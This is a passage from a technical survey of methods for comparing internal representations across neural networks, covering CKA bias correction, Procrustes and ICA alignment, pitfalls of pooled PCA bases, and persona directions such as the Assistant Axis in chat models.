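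*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. When both models have width d, the formula reduces to d/(d + n + 1).

| Inputs | Approximate CKA of unrelated noise, width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 |
| 40,000 | 0.09 |

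The formula assumes equal variance in every dimension. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias grows with the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy, so it is usually smaller for real activations than the formula predicts.

Murphy and colleagues also tested for this problem by comparing two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at photographs. Uncorrected CKA was high and rose through the layers of both networks, but it barely changed when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs. After correction, the shuffled recordings scored zero. The correctly matched brain scans (fMRI) had a small positive score, but the correctly matched magnetic recordings (MEG) did not.

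The correction, known as debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal of each table. Those entries are each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so they agree automatically between models. The debiased estimator averages zero for unrelated data, so it can be slightly negative. Some recent work on language models uses debiased CKA as the main measure, including *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026).

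Procrustes and other fitted maps can overfit, so researchers usually fit the map on some of the inputs and measure the agreement on the rest. If the map overfits the first set, agreement on the second will be poor.

Shuffling works for any measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn it into a general procedure. They shuffle the order of one model's inputs 200 times, compute the score each time, and take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

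(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search, or deeper models will look more alike.

Calibration weakens some of the evidence that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve. On 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. So most of the apparent convergence in these global measures came from the models' width and depth. A measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, and its correlation stayed at about 0.85.

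Shuffling treats all inputs as interchangeable, a weakness that Gröger and colleagues acknowledge. If the inputs are tokens from 50 documents, two models' representations can be similar merely because both encode which document each token comes from, and shuffling freely across documents will make that look like a more detailed similarity. Shuffling only within documents avoids this.

A score correlation between two components chosen in advance needs fewer controls, because neither PCA run uses the other model's data. A researcher who picks the best match from a table of correlations still needs the shuffling control. None of these controls helps if someone chose or optimized the inputs to raise the measured similarity.

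### Matching components one by one

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) tested whether the principal components of different vision models correspond in order in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They projected images onto the top 40 components of each model and fitted a linear map from one model's 40 scores to another's. They rescaled each row of the map to length 1 and summed its squared weights within five places of the diagonal. A total near 1 for component 12 means that components 7 to 17 of the other model are enough to predict it.

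The maps were almost diagonal for pairs of CLIP models, which learn from images and captions, even when one was a convolutional network (a ResNet) and the other was a transformer. The correspondence also held well within groups of ResNets, especially for the leading components, but not for transformers trained on labelled images. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the top components of different models represent the same abstract knowledge in the same order.

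That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. The band covers 11 of the 40 positions, so evenly spread weights would put 28% of the total inside it, and components that had swapped or mixed with their neighbours would still pass. The weights are also biased towards weak components. A model's own scores are uncorrelated with each other, so in an exact fit each weight is a score correlation divided by the standard deviation of the source component, and weaker components get larger weights for the same correlation. This makes the diagonal look weaker for the leading components, where the result is, if anything, understated, and stronger for components near the 40th.

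A year later, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira got a very different result for language in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024). They compared GloVe, a set of word vectors, with four small transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. They collected 50,000 activations from each transformer and matched axes between models by correlation. They saw no meaningful axes common to all five models when they used principal components, but found more than 100 when they used independent component analysis (ICA). The maximum possible was 300, because GloVe has only 300 dimensions.

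ICA starts from the principal components. It rescales each column of scores to a variance of 1, then rotates the result to make the columns as statistically independent as possible. After the rescaling, every direction has the same variance, so PCA can't distinguish one set of axes from another. ICA uses the shape of the distributions instead. In practice it finds axes along which most words have values near zero and a few, such as words about light or the names of chemical elements, have very large ones. Because these distributions are lopsided, the sign of each axis can be set by pointing it towards the long tail.

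An earlier paper from the same group, *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), found this contrast between languages. It compared word vectors for seven languages, each set trained on separate text. After matching, the ICA axes lined up well and the PCA axes less well.

Principal components matched in the vision models but not in the language models, probably in part because of the eigengap, the difference between neighbouring variances. Moayeri and colleagues used only the top 40 components, where the variances tend to be furthest apart. Yamagiwa and colleagues used every component, including those far down the list, which mix easily because their variances are almost equal. ICA doesn't depend on gaps between variances, so it can recover matching axes inside a subspace where PCA picks arbitrary ones.

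The two studies also use different standards for a match. A mixture of neighbouring components counts as a success within the vision study's band of 11, but as a failure when each axis has to match a single axis. Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked for shared axes in heatmaps of the words with the largest values, which favours axes where a few words stand out. Two models' PC1s could have a score correlation of 0.9 and still look blank on such a plot if their scores were spread smoothly over thousands of words. Their result is good evidence that ICA axes are shared, but weaker evidence that the leading principal components are not.

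The vision models, apart from CLIP, had also all trained on the same images, while the language models had different training text and different tokenizers. Listing the score correlations by rank for both sets of models would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Five language models in one space

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, October 2026) applied Procrustes alignment to five language models with between one and two billion parameters. Four are transformers from different organizations. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which reads text by updating a fixed-size memory. The researchers wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text, and later repeated the work with 200 new texts.

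The models have widths of 1,536 or 2,048, so PCA first reduced each to 100 dimensions. Generalized Procrustes analysis then aligned all five at once:

1. Start with one model's activations as a provisional consensus.
2. Rotate every model's activations as close as possible to the consensus, using the singular value decomposition.
3. Replace the consensus with the average of the rotated activations.
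4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

They tested the result on texts not used in the fit. For each text, they checked whether its position according to one model was nearest to the same text's position according to another model, out of 32 candidates. At the final layer, this succeeded 91% of the time for the first set of texts and 93% for the second, against a chance level of 3%. Linear maps fitted separately to each pair of models did worse, at 82% and 85%, probably because they had far more free parameters than 128 training texts could determine.

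An early version of the analysis fitted the rotations on only the training texts but ran PCA on all the texts, including the test texts. This raised accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The increase is small compared with the advantage over linear maps, but the mistake is easy to make because PCA on a single model doesn't look like part of the alignment.

Sample size also limited the number of components. Accuracy improved as the researchers kept more components, then levelled off from 200. This plateau would have appeared whatever the models were like, because 128 centred training texts span only 127 dimensions and any further components have zero variance. The researchers had initially read it as a property of the models.

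Another result turned out to be weak when compared with shuffled data. When the researchers averaged the texts in each category and compared how the models arranged the categories, the agreement was 0.91. Two categories, computer code and foreign languages, were far from everything else in every model, and without them the agreement fell to 0.81. Shuffled categories scored 0.63 on average, so the result was barely significant. For individual texts, the final-layer agreement was only about 0.65, but the shuffled average was zero, so it is much better evidence.

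In the middle layers, rotation reached 26% to 40% accuracy, while linear maps reached 56% to 67%. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that rotation works well only where the models have converged. Another possible reason is that, in their PCA results, the first two components held at least 98% of the variance across the middle layers of the four transformers. Those two components would dominate a Procrustes fit, and a rotation can't rescale them.

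Those two components might not describe the content of the texts. In three of the transformers, the first token had the largest activation in every text, a known effect called an attention sink. If that activation is nearly the same each time, it contributes more to the average over tokens in short texts than in long ones, and PC1 would mostly reflect length. Two models' PC1 scores could then correlate strongly just because both reflect text length. Correlating PC1 scores with the number of tokens would test this conjecture.

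The retrieval test gives little information about individual components, because a rotation that maps one model's PC1 onto another's PC5 would score just as well as one that matches the components in order.

### How many components carry the agreement

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues measured how much of the similarity between an image model and two text models lies in the models' leading components. They took 10,000 captioned images from each of two collections, projected each model's activations onto its first p components, and recomputed several similarity scores. For CKA and two related measures, ten components reproduced most of the full similarity and sometimes slightly exceeded it, while random subspaces needed many more dimensions. Nearest-neighbour agreement, however, needed about 100 components.

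For CKA, this result partly follows from how the score is calculated. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions and its eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first ten components then have 41% of the variance but 94% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is what matters for CKA. Those ten would account for most of the score even if the models matched equally well on all 768. The nearest-neighbour result is more informative because it suggests that components well beyond the tenth also contain shared structure.

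A high CKA also doesn't imply that the first ten components match one by one. CKA is the same whether A's PC1 corresponds to B's PC1 or to an even mixture of B's first three PCs, if those three have equal variances.

The main part of the study used Procrustes alignment in a harder setting, where the method didn't know which caption belonged to which image. The method guesses a matching from clusters of points, fits a rotation, improves the matching, and repeats. CKA, measured afterwards on correctly paired data, predicted fairly well where this would succeed. Across 14 pairs of data types, from brain scans to galaxy images, CKA explained 69% of the variation in alignment quality.

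One of the exceptions involved two kinds of measurement on the same cells, gene activity and surface proteins. CKA was 0.96, close to its maximum. Yet after alignment, an average of 22% of the candidates were closer to a cell than its true partner was. Chance would give 50%, and an excellent alignment would give nearly zero. The two kinds of data agreed on only 14% of nearest neighbours. A few large shared components would produce this combination of high CKA and poor matching of individual cells.

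## What goes wrong when one PCA basis is fitted to pooled data

A researcher can stack several sets of activations into one matrix and run PCA once, instead of running it on each set separately. This produces a pooled or "global" PCA basis, a single set of principal directions for all the data. The phrase has no standard definition, and the risks depend on what the researcher pooled.

Data are usually pooled to get one set of axes. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) plot the occurrences of a word such as "current", which means different things in physics and economics, at a model's embedding layer and again at its final layer. If each layer had its own PCA, the points could appear to move between the two plots only because the axes had rotated. Marques and colleagues therefore fit one basis to both layers, and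 accept that neither layer gets its own best two-dimensional projection. They use the model's full-width representations, not the plot, to measure how well the meanings separate.

Pooling datasets or groups of inputs is the simplest case, because one model at one layer produced all the activations. Layers of the same model share coordinates, but their means and scales can differ a lot. The embedding layer gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, apart from position information, so if Marques and colleagues' basis covers one word at a time, it mostly describes the final layer and the distance between the embedding and final layers. Pooling models makes sense only if they share coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version roughly do.

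### When the difference between groups becomes PC1

Suppose one model processes two equally large groups of inputs with mean activations m and −m, so the overall mean is zero. An activation from the first group is m + e, where e is its deviation from the group's mean, and

(m + e)(m + e)ᵀ = mmᵀ + meᵀ + emᵀ + eeᵀ

Averaging over the group removes the two middle terms, because the deviations average zero, and turns the last term into the group's own covariance matrix, C_A. The second group gives C_B + mmᵀ, since the two minus signs cancel. The pooled covariance matrix is therefore

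C = (C_A + C_B)/2 + mmᵀ

Researchers looking for a concept direction add this same extra term on purpose by randomly reversing signs, but here it is usually unwanted.

Suppose the activations in each group have a variance of 4 along a topic direction and 1 along a perpendicular format direction. The groups use different prompt templates, which put their means at 3 and −3 along the format direction. Separate PCAs find topic as PC1 in both groups, so the absolute cosine between the two PC1s is 1. In the pooled data, the offset adds 3² = 9 to the variance along the format direction, for a total of 10, so PC1 is format. This pooled PC1 is perpendicular to each group's PC1 and accounts for only 20% of the variance within each group.

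If two models process the same pooled prompts, PC1 may separate the templates in both. The two models' PC1 scores will then correlate strongly, even if the models arrange the topics in completely different ways.

The extra term also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If a share p of the inputs comes from one group and the means differ by Δ, the term is p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ. In the example, the means are 6 apart.

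| Share of inputs from the smaller group | Variance added by the offset | Total variance along format | Pooled PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 10 | Format |
| 10% | 3.24 | 4.24 | Format, narrowly |
| 5% | 1.71 | 2.71 | Topic |

So PC1 can switch from format to topic without any change in the model or in either group's distribution.

When the offset between two groups of activations is small, the pooled plot hides a real difference. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. The activations for the two datasets overlapped completely on the first two components of the combined data, yet a linear classifier could separate them. The first ten components held less than 30% of the variance, and the difference between the two groups lay in directions with little variance.

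Sometimes the offset is what the researcher wants to find. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pools sentences in two languages to find a direction that separates them. It computes 150 components and picks the one on which the two languages' scores differ most, relative to their spread. This is safer than assuming that PC1 is the right direction, but the offset can still be split between several components, and then the chosen one captures only part of it.

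### Six contrasts and one dominant component

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) pooled contrasts instead of raw activations. They studied how five models represent six aspects of their situation, such as whether someone is testing them, how capable they are and who will read the answer. For each aspect, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different opening instructions, and averaged the difference in activation across the pairs. They then ran PCA on the six averages. PC1 accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance, depending on the model.

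Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each aspect. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, as the largest absolute cosine in any model was 0.25 and the average was below 0.06 in every model. They conclude that PC1 reflects a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, while the probes capture what is specific to each aspect.

It is doubtful that PC1 is a general signal for a modified prompt, because both prompts in each pair contain an instruction. For example, one prompt tells the model that its answer will be scored, and the other that a friend is asking casually. Such a signal should be present in both prompts and cancel in the subtraction.

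One long difference can produce a large PC1 even when the differences share no signal. If the six differences are all perpendicular, and one has a length of 10 while the others have a length of 1, PC1 accounts for about 95% of the variance, with or without centring. Centring would remove any signal that is identical in all six differences, and Li and colleagues don't report whether they centred them. The cosines between the six raw differences would help to show whether they share one dominant signal. If they do, most of those cosines should be close to 1.

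The low cosines between probes are also hard to interpret without knowing how closely replicate probes agree. With at most 320 training prompts and thousands of coordinates, many different directions can separate two classes, so even two probes for the same aspect might have a low cosine if they were trained on different prompts. Each probe comes from whichever layer gave the best accuracy, which in Qwen3-14B was layer 4 for effort and layer 18 for audience. For the largest Qwen model and Llama-4, every layer's accuracy is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that each test set had only seven prompts.

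The probes for the Qwen models were about 80% accurate on a new set of factual questions, so the probes do contain some real signal. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a dominant component can hide contrasts that a trained classifier can detect, but weak evidence about what that component represents.

### A direction halfway between two models

Pooling can also make two different models look similar. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version each vary along a single direction with variance 1, the first along the unit vector a and the second along b. After centring each model separately, the pooled covariance matrix is (aaᵀ + bbᵀ)/2. Let c be the cosine between a and b, and reverse b if necessary so that c is positive. Then

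(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)(a + b) = (1 + c)(a + b)

so a + b is an eigenvector. The only other direction with any variance is a − b, which has the smaller eigenvalue, so pooled PC1 is a + b rescaled to length 1. Its cosine with each model's own PC1 is

√((1 + c)/2)

| Absolute cosine between the two models' PC1s | Absolute cosine of each with pooled PC1 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
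| 0.80 | 0.95 |

Two models that share almost nothing each have an absolute cosine of 0.71 with the pooled direction. If c is exactly zero, the two eigenvalues are equal and PC1 can be any direction in the plane of a and b.

With more models, the cosine between each model's PC1 and pooled PC1 falls but remains far above chance. If ten models' PC1s all have cosines of 0.02 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.34 with pooled PC1. The comparison is circular because each model's activations helped determine pooled PC1. Leaving the model being compared out of the fit fixes this. In the ten-model example, the cosine between the omitted model's PC1 and the PC1 of the other nine is only 0.06. With two models, leaving one out gives c, the cosine between their PC1s.

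A tiny eigengap in the pooled data is also a warning sign. When c is 0.02, the first two pooled components hold 51% and 49% of the variance.

Projecting each model's PC1 onto the first ten pooled components before computing the cosine also raises the chance level to an average of about 0.26.

### Scale, sample size and very large coordinates

Tripling one model's activations multiplies its variance by nine, so that model largely determines the pooled basis. When c is 0.5 and both models have a cosine of 0.87 with pooled PC1, tripling the first model's activations raises its cosine to 0.999 and lowers the second model's to 0.54, although neither model's own PC1 has changed. Collecting nine times as many inputs from the first model has the same effect.

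Unequal samples can arise by accident. Tokenizers split the same sentences into more tokens in some languages than in others, and each token adds a row to the pooled data. To prevent this imbalance, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, took 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages.

Layers can also influence a pooled basis unequally. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) extracts principal directions from all layers of a model at once and finds that the lower layers have the largest weights. Directions from the top layers alone still correlated strongly with the all-layer directions, which the paper takes as a sign of one pattern across the whole model. The top layers had the smallest weights in the joint fit, so their agreement with it is less circular than the lower layers'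 would be.

A few very large values can account for most of the variance in pooled data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause was massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first in the text. In effect, those tokens are a very small group with a very large offset. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, that coordinate's variance is about 1,000.

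Dropping the first token is not always enough. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%.

When one component is this large, total explained variance is a poor measure of how well a basis describes the data. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and a method reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total, here nearly 900 times. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training and then added it back. A researcher comparing models can likewise remove PC1, repeat the comparison, and report both results.

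Holmström and colleagues found a similar problem with a score for how much a model's languages share a representation. The score uses only the components that together hold 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, this cutoff kept just two components at the layer where the score peaked, and the information about a token's language was mostly in the discarded directions. In XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, the same cutoff kept 1,702 components. XGLM scored 0.03, the same as the mainly English OPT-6.7B, even though it was much better at applying skills learned in English to other languages (0.55 against 0.41 on a combined test score). The score seems to have depended heavily on how the variance was spread over the components.

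### What a fixed basis can do

A shared basis does make scores comparable across groups. If the direction v and the centre stay fixed, a score of 2 refers to the same position along the same line for every group. This is useful for following a model through training or measuring how far apart two groups are. These uses don't require v to be the leading direction of any group, and the comparability of the scores is no evidence that it is.

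The basis can also come from data outside the comparison. A researcher studying several fine-tuned versions of a model can fit PCA to the base model's activations on a separate set of texts, then project each version's activations onto those directions. The fine-tuned versions then have no influence on the axes, but the axes may miss whatever fine-tuning added.

Pooling also reduces sampling error when groups share directions. Fathi, Cremona and Severino (2026), in *Globally aligned Principal Component Analysis for multi-group data*, simulated eight groups with 50 observations of ten variables. Even when the groups' three true directions were almost the same, the subspaces from separate PCAs had an average overlap of only 0.57, compared with 0.3 for random subspaces. The overlap was low mainly because each sample was small.

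### Centring and scaling each group

Subtracting the pooled mean leaves the offsets between groups. Subtracting each group's own mean removes them, along with the mmᵀ term, so PCA describes only variation within groups. Dividing each group's centred activations by the square root of that group's total variance then gives all groups equal influence, provided they have equal numbers of inputs. This division scales all of a group's activations by the same factor, so it doesn't change the group's principal directions.

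Centring can remove important information, though. If one dataset contains mostly medical questions and another mostly legal ones, the difference between their means partly reflects their content, so it is better to report that difference separately than to discard it.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting each model's mean and rescaling every activation to length 1 consistently raised the measured alignment between models. This suggests that part of the disagreement between models comes from their means and scales. The paper's measures compare how two models arrange the same inputs, so the result doesn't show directly that principal directions align better.

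Centring doesn't always remove dominant components. Holmström and colleagues found that random pairs of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, which indicates a large common mean. After centring, OPT's variance was spread over thousands of components, but two components still accounted for 98% of Qwen's variance.

Rescaling each activation to the same length limits the influence of tokens with unusually large activations. *Skin-Deep* (2026) repeats PCA on activations rescaled to length 1 to check whether harmful and harmless prompts still separate without differences in magnitude.

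With matching inputs, a researcher can pool scores instead of directions. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for translations of the same material:

1. Centre each language's activations on that language's own mean.
2. Reduce each language to a set of perpendicular score vectors of length 1, with one entry per input.
3. Place the score vectors side by side and find the patterns across inputs that the languages have most in common.
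4. Map these patterns back to each language's own directions in activation space.

The same pattern can therefore lie along different directions in different languages, and no language dominates just because its scale is larger. But weak components count as much as strong ones, as they do in canonical correlation.

### Comparing separate and pooled fits

The most direct test of a pooled basis is to compare it with a separate PCA for each group. If V contains the first r pooled directions and C_g is a group's own covariance matrix, the share of that group's variance they explain is

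tr(VᵀC_gV) / tr(C_g)

No set of r components explains more of a group's variance than the group's own first r components. If the first r pooled components explain much less, they miss much of what varies in that group. In the topic and format example, pooled PC1 explains 20% of each group's variance, while the group's own PC1 explains 80%.

Measuring explained variance on data outside the fit also helps. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance among their average activations for different characters. The same components explained 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses.

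Fathi and colleagues fitted PCA separately to five Canadian regions and to the pooled national data, using eight census variables for 2,895 municipalities. In four regions, PC1 was within 26° of the national PC1. In Atlantic Canada the angle was 75°, or an absolute cosine of 0.26.

The Atlantic region is less unusual than that angle suggests. A direction 19° from the national PC1 explained 28.6% of the region's variance, close to the 34.5% for the region's own PC1 and well above the 12.5% average for eight perpendicular directions. The overlap between the regional and national subspaces was 0.65 with three components and 0.91 with four, where the chance level is 0.5. The third and fourth national components explained similar shares of the variance (14.0% and 12.3%), so a cutoff after the third probably excluded a direction that matters in Atlantic Canada. Much of the apparent difference therefore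 seems to come from the order of the components and the cutoff.

### A compromise between group and pooled directions

The method that Fathi and colleagues propose, globally aligned PCA, replaces each group's covariance matrix with

C_g + ρ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + ρᵣvᵣvᵣᵀ

where v₁ to vᵣ are the pooled directions and each ρ is a weight of zero or more. The added terms increase the apparent variance of any direction x by ρ times its squared cosine with the corresponding pooled direction. With weights of zero, the result is ordinary PCA on the group. As the weights grow, the group's leading components approach the pooled ones, in order if the weights are in descending order.

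In a simulation where the groups differed more, moderate weights raised the average overlap with the pooled subspace from 0.54 to 0.93 and lowered the variance explained within groups from 57.9% to 51.8%. The pooled basis explained 44.2%. To choose the weights, a researcher can set a limit, such as a 5% relative loss of explained variance, and use the strongest alignment that keeps every group within that limit.

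This is useful for making comparable plots or indices, but the aligned components can't be used as evidence that groups are similar. In the earlier example, two models vary along perpendicular directions a and b. If the pooled direction lies halfway between a and b, a weight of 1 turns each model's aligned PC1 22.5° towards it. The two aligned PC1s are then 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71, and all of that similarity comes from the method because the original cosine was 0.

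Globally aligned PCA also doesn't remove offsets. Fathi and colleagues compute the pooled directions around the overall mean, so if pooled PC1 separates the groups, the method pulls every group towards that direction. Their simulation couldn't reveal this because every group had a mean of zero. Computing the pooled directions from the average within-group covariance would avoid the problem.

An older method, Flury's common principal components, fits one set of directions to all groups but lets the variance along each direction differ between groups. It assumes that the groups share these directions, which is often what a comparison of models is meant to test.

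### Many regions instead of one basis

Even activations from one model and one dataset may behave like pooled data if they form many clusters. Barez and colleagues note that much of the information researchers want from activations depends on region or context, and that a single set of high-variance directions can't capture it.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activations as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and covariance. An activation in region k has the form

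x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centre, the columns of W_k are a few local directions, z contains the positions along them, and ε is noise. Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covered films, and its local directions distinguished genres. Another covered the word "National", with local directions for the different contexts in which the word appears.

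A single PCA mixes variation within regions with variation between them. The covariance matrix of the pooled data is the average covariance within regions plus the covariance of the region centres, which extends the two-group formula to thousands of groups. Two models could therefore have similar PC1s because their regions lie in similar places, even if activations vary differently inside each region.

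The local directions are also ambiguous, because rotating the columns of W_k among themselves leaves the region's covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the local subspace, not any single direction, as meaningful. For this reason, principal angles between subspaces compare regions better than cosines between individual columns.

Shafran and colleagues tested the regions on steering and on locating concepts within a model, but not on comparing models. Comparing models would first require matching their regions, which can be hard to match. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's increasingly corresponded to particular words, while most of Llama's still covered broad topics, so a region in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

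## Persona directions compared across models, training stages and languages

Lu and colleagues studied personas, the characters a chat model can adopt, especially the helpful Assistant that developers train it to play by default. They compared principal components between three models that do not share coordinates, and between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, whose coordinates are roughly the same.

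### From 275 roles to principal components

The study covered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had five steps:

1. With the help of another language model, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editors and consultants to ghosts and hive minds.
2. They prepared five system prompts for each role (instructions that come before the conversation) and 240 questions. Every combination of prompt and question produced one response, or 1,200 responses per role.
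3. A language model acting as judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play, in which the model still identifies itself as an AI, and no role-play. The researchers discarded the last group and kept a role if it had at least ten responses in either of the others.
4. They averaged the residual-stream activations at the middle layer over all the response tokens. A role with enough responses of both kinds produced two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".
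5. They subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and ran PCA on the result, with 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

In all three models, PC1 ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and bohemians to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues averaged each model's activations when it answered as the default Assistant. This average lay 3% of the way in from the edge of the range on PC1, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine components. They therefore interpret PC1 as a measure of how closely a persona resembles the Assistant.

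Including partial role-play vectors may explain part of PC1's prominence. There were more vectors than roles, so at least 102 to 188 roles, depending on the model, must have supplied both a full and a partial role-play vector. PCA therefore pooled two groups whose means probably differ along an Assistant-like direction, which would add variance along it. Repeating PCA on only the full role-play vectors would show how large this effect is.

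### Comparing role scores instead of directions

Because the three models have different widths, Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along the components rather than the components themselves. In each model, they took the cosine between each role vector and a component, which is the role's score divided by the length of its vector. They then correlated these cosines between models across the roles. The result is close to an ordinary correlation of scores, but roles with unusually long vectors influence it less.

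| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma with either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | Near zero |

If two models scored 275 independent roles at random, the absolute correlation between their scores would average about 0.05. Many of the actual roles are near-synonyms, which raises the correlation expected by chance, but 0.92 is still far above it. This is good evidence that the three separately developed models arrange the roles in much the same order along their main direction of variation.

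The correlation of 0.92 is stronger evidence that the three models order the roles similarly than it is about why they do. All three received the same roles, prompts and questions, and the same judge selected their responses, which removed some possible differences between them. Each model also wrote its own responses, and the activations are averages over that text. A bard's answers presumably differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and layout whichever model writes them, so PC1 may partly reflect writing style. Running PCA on word counts from the same responses would help test this. If the first component of the word counts put the roles in a similar order, the correlation would be little evidence about personas in particular.

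The low values for Gemma come from comparing components of the same rank, so Gemma's PC2 could still match a mixture of Qwen's PC2 and PC3. They also depend on the choice of items. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant", representing each trait by the difference in activation between prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it. For each of the first three components, the correlation was then at least 0.70 between every pair of models.

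Gemma is also an outlier in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), which compares contrast directions from five model families through a shared set of anchors. Gemma's direction for mathematics had cosines of 0.62 to 0.63 with those of the other families, but its directions for factual and scientific content had cosines of −0.07 to −0.14. These negative values correspond to angles of 94° to 98°, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. The paper interprets them as a sign that Gemma's directions point the opposite way, but a true reversal would give a cosine near −1.

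In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss Lu and colleagues' results as evidence that personas occupy a space with only a few important dimensions. They call the evidence promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

### When PC1 is a different axis

A different set of roles can produce a different PC1. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied the same centring and PCA to eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant in Llama 3.2-3B. PC1 separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and the default assistant lay near the honest group. One would expect this separation from the difference between the group means, because the two groups were chosen for their contrast and are nearly equal in size.

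*The Granularity Axis* (2026) finds a granularity direction that follows social roles from the micro to the macro scale. Its cosine with the Assistant direction was only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-8B. With the Assistant direction projected out, the granularity direction still had a cosine of 0.94 with PC1 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama.

PC1 can also differ between models when the roles are the same. Lu and colleagues found that PC1 in Llama 3.1 70B did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and that the default Assistant did not lie at either end. The Assistant-like direction may have had slightly less variance than another direction, which would rank it below PC1.

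For this reason, Lu and colleagues recommend a contrast vector called the Assistant Axis, which is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the full role-play vectors. The subtraction fixes the sign, and the result doesn't depend on how PCA ranks the components. In the three main models, the vector's cosine with PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to about 45°, so the two directions are related but not interchangeable. Steering with either had similar effects on how readily the models took on other personas. However, PC1 prevented fewer harmful responses when used for activation capping, which stops an activation's projection from falling below a set minimum.

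### Base and instruction-tuned Gemma

When both versions of Gemma processed the same responses, the cosines between their first, second and third components were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets as nearly identical. They also report that the two models' vectors for each role had a cosine above 0.99. Given such similar role vectors, the 34° angle between the third components is puzzling.

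A large common mean could explain this, although Lu and colleagues don't discuss it. PCA uses centred vectors, whereas the role vectors as they define them are plain averages, which include whatever all roles have in common. Suppose a role's vector is m + r in the base model and m + r′ in the instruction-tuned one. Here m is the common mean, and r and r′ are the role's deviations from it, both perpendicular to m and s times as long. If the cosine between r and r′ is c, the cosine between the full vectors is

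(1 + s²c) / (1 + s²)

| Length of the deviation relative to the mean (s) | Full cosine if c = 0 | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.960 |

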